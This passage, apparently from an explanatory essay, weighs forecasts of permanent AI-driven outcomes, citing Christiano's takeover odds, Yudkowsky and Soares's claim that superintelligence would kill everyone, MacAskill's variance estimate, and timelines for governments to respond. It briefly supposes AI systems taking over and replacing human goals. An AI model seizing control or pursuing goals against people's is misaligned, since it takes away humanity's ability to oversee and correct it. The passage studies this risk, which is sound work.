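Estimates of such small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when it asked for a percentage, and about one in 15 million when it asked for an answer in the form "one in how many".

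A few individuals have given forecasts closer to the claim. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. At least 24 of those 46 percentage points must come from futures without a takeover, which could include catastrophic wars between people with new weapons or bad institutions that nobody could later remove. Christiano warned that the numbers were imprecise and that on different days he might say 33, 50 or 66 percent without having learned anything new.

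Yudkowsky is far more certain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book gives no date because it argues that the result is easier to predict than the timing, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. If the book is right, the goals of machines would replace human ones, and the outcome would be permanent for us. That would not settle whether the machines would keep their goals or begin to compete with one another.

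MacAskill has estimated that events this century will settle about a third of the variance (a measure of spread) in how valuable the future turns out to be. This could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. It could also mean that this century is certain to settle some things and leave most of them open. In that second case, someone in 2100 who knew everything that had happened would still be about 82 percent as uncertain as we are (the square root of two thirds, measuring uncertainty by the standard deviation). Only the first case includes a real chance of the complete lock-in that the claim describes.

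There is little reason to trust anyone's skill at making such estimates. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, but in Todd's comparison they were among the worst at predicting AI benchmarks only 18 months ahead, even with plenty of data. AI researchers know about AI, but the third and fourth propositions depend at least as much on politics and on how competing agents would behave over thousands of years, and nobody has been able to check forecasts over such a long period and learn from the errors.

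Arrival dates affect permanence indirectly, by determining how long governments have to prepare. In 1974, scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. If the median expert is right about 2050, there is time for several negotiations of that length. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be about a year, which is why they want companies to pause and governments to agree on limits. With so little time, rival powers would probably have no treaty in place when AGI arrived. They might then keep competing, or one company might get far enough ahead to stop the others, but the date alone isn't enough to predict which.
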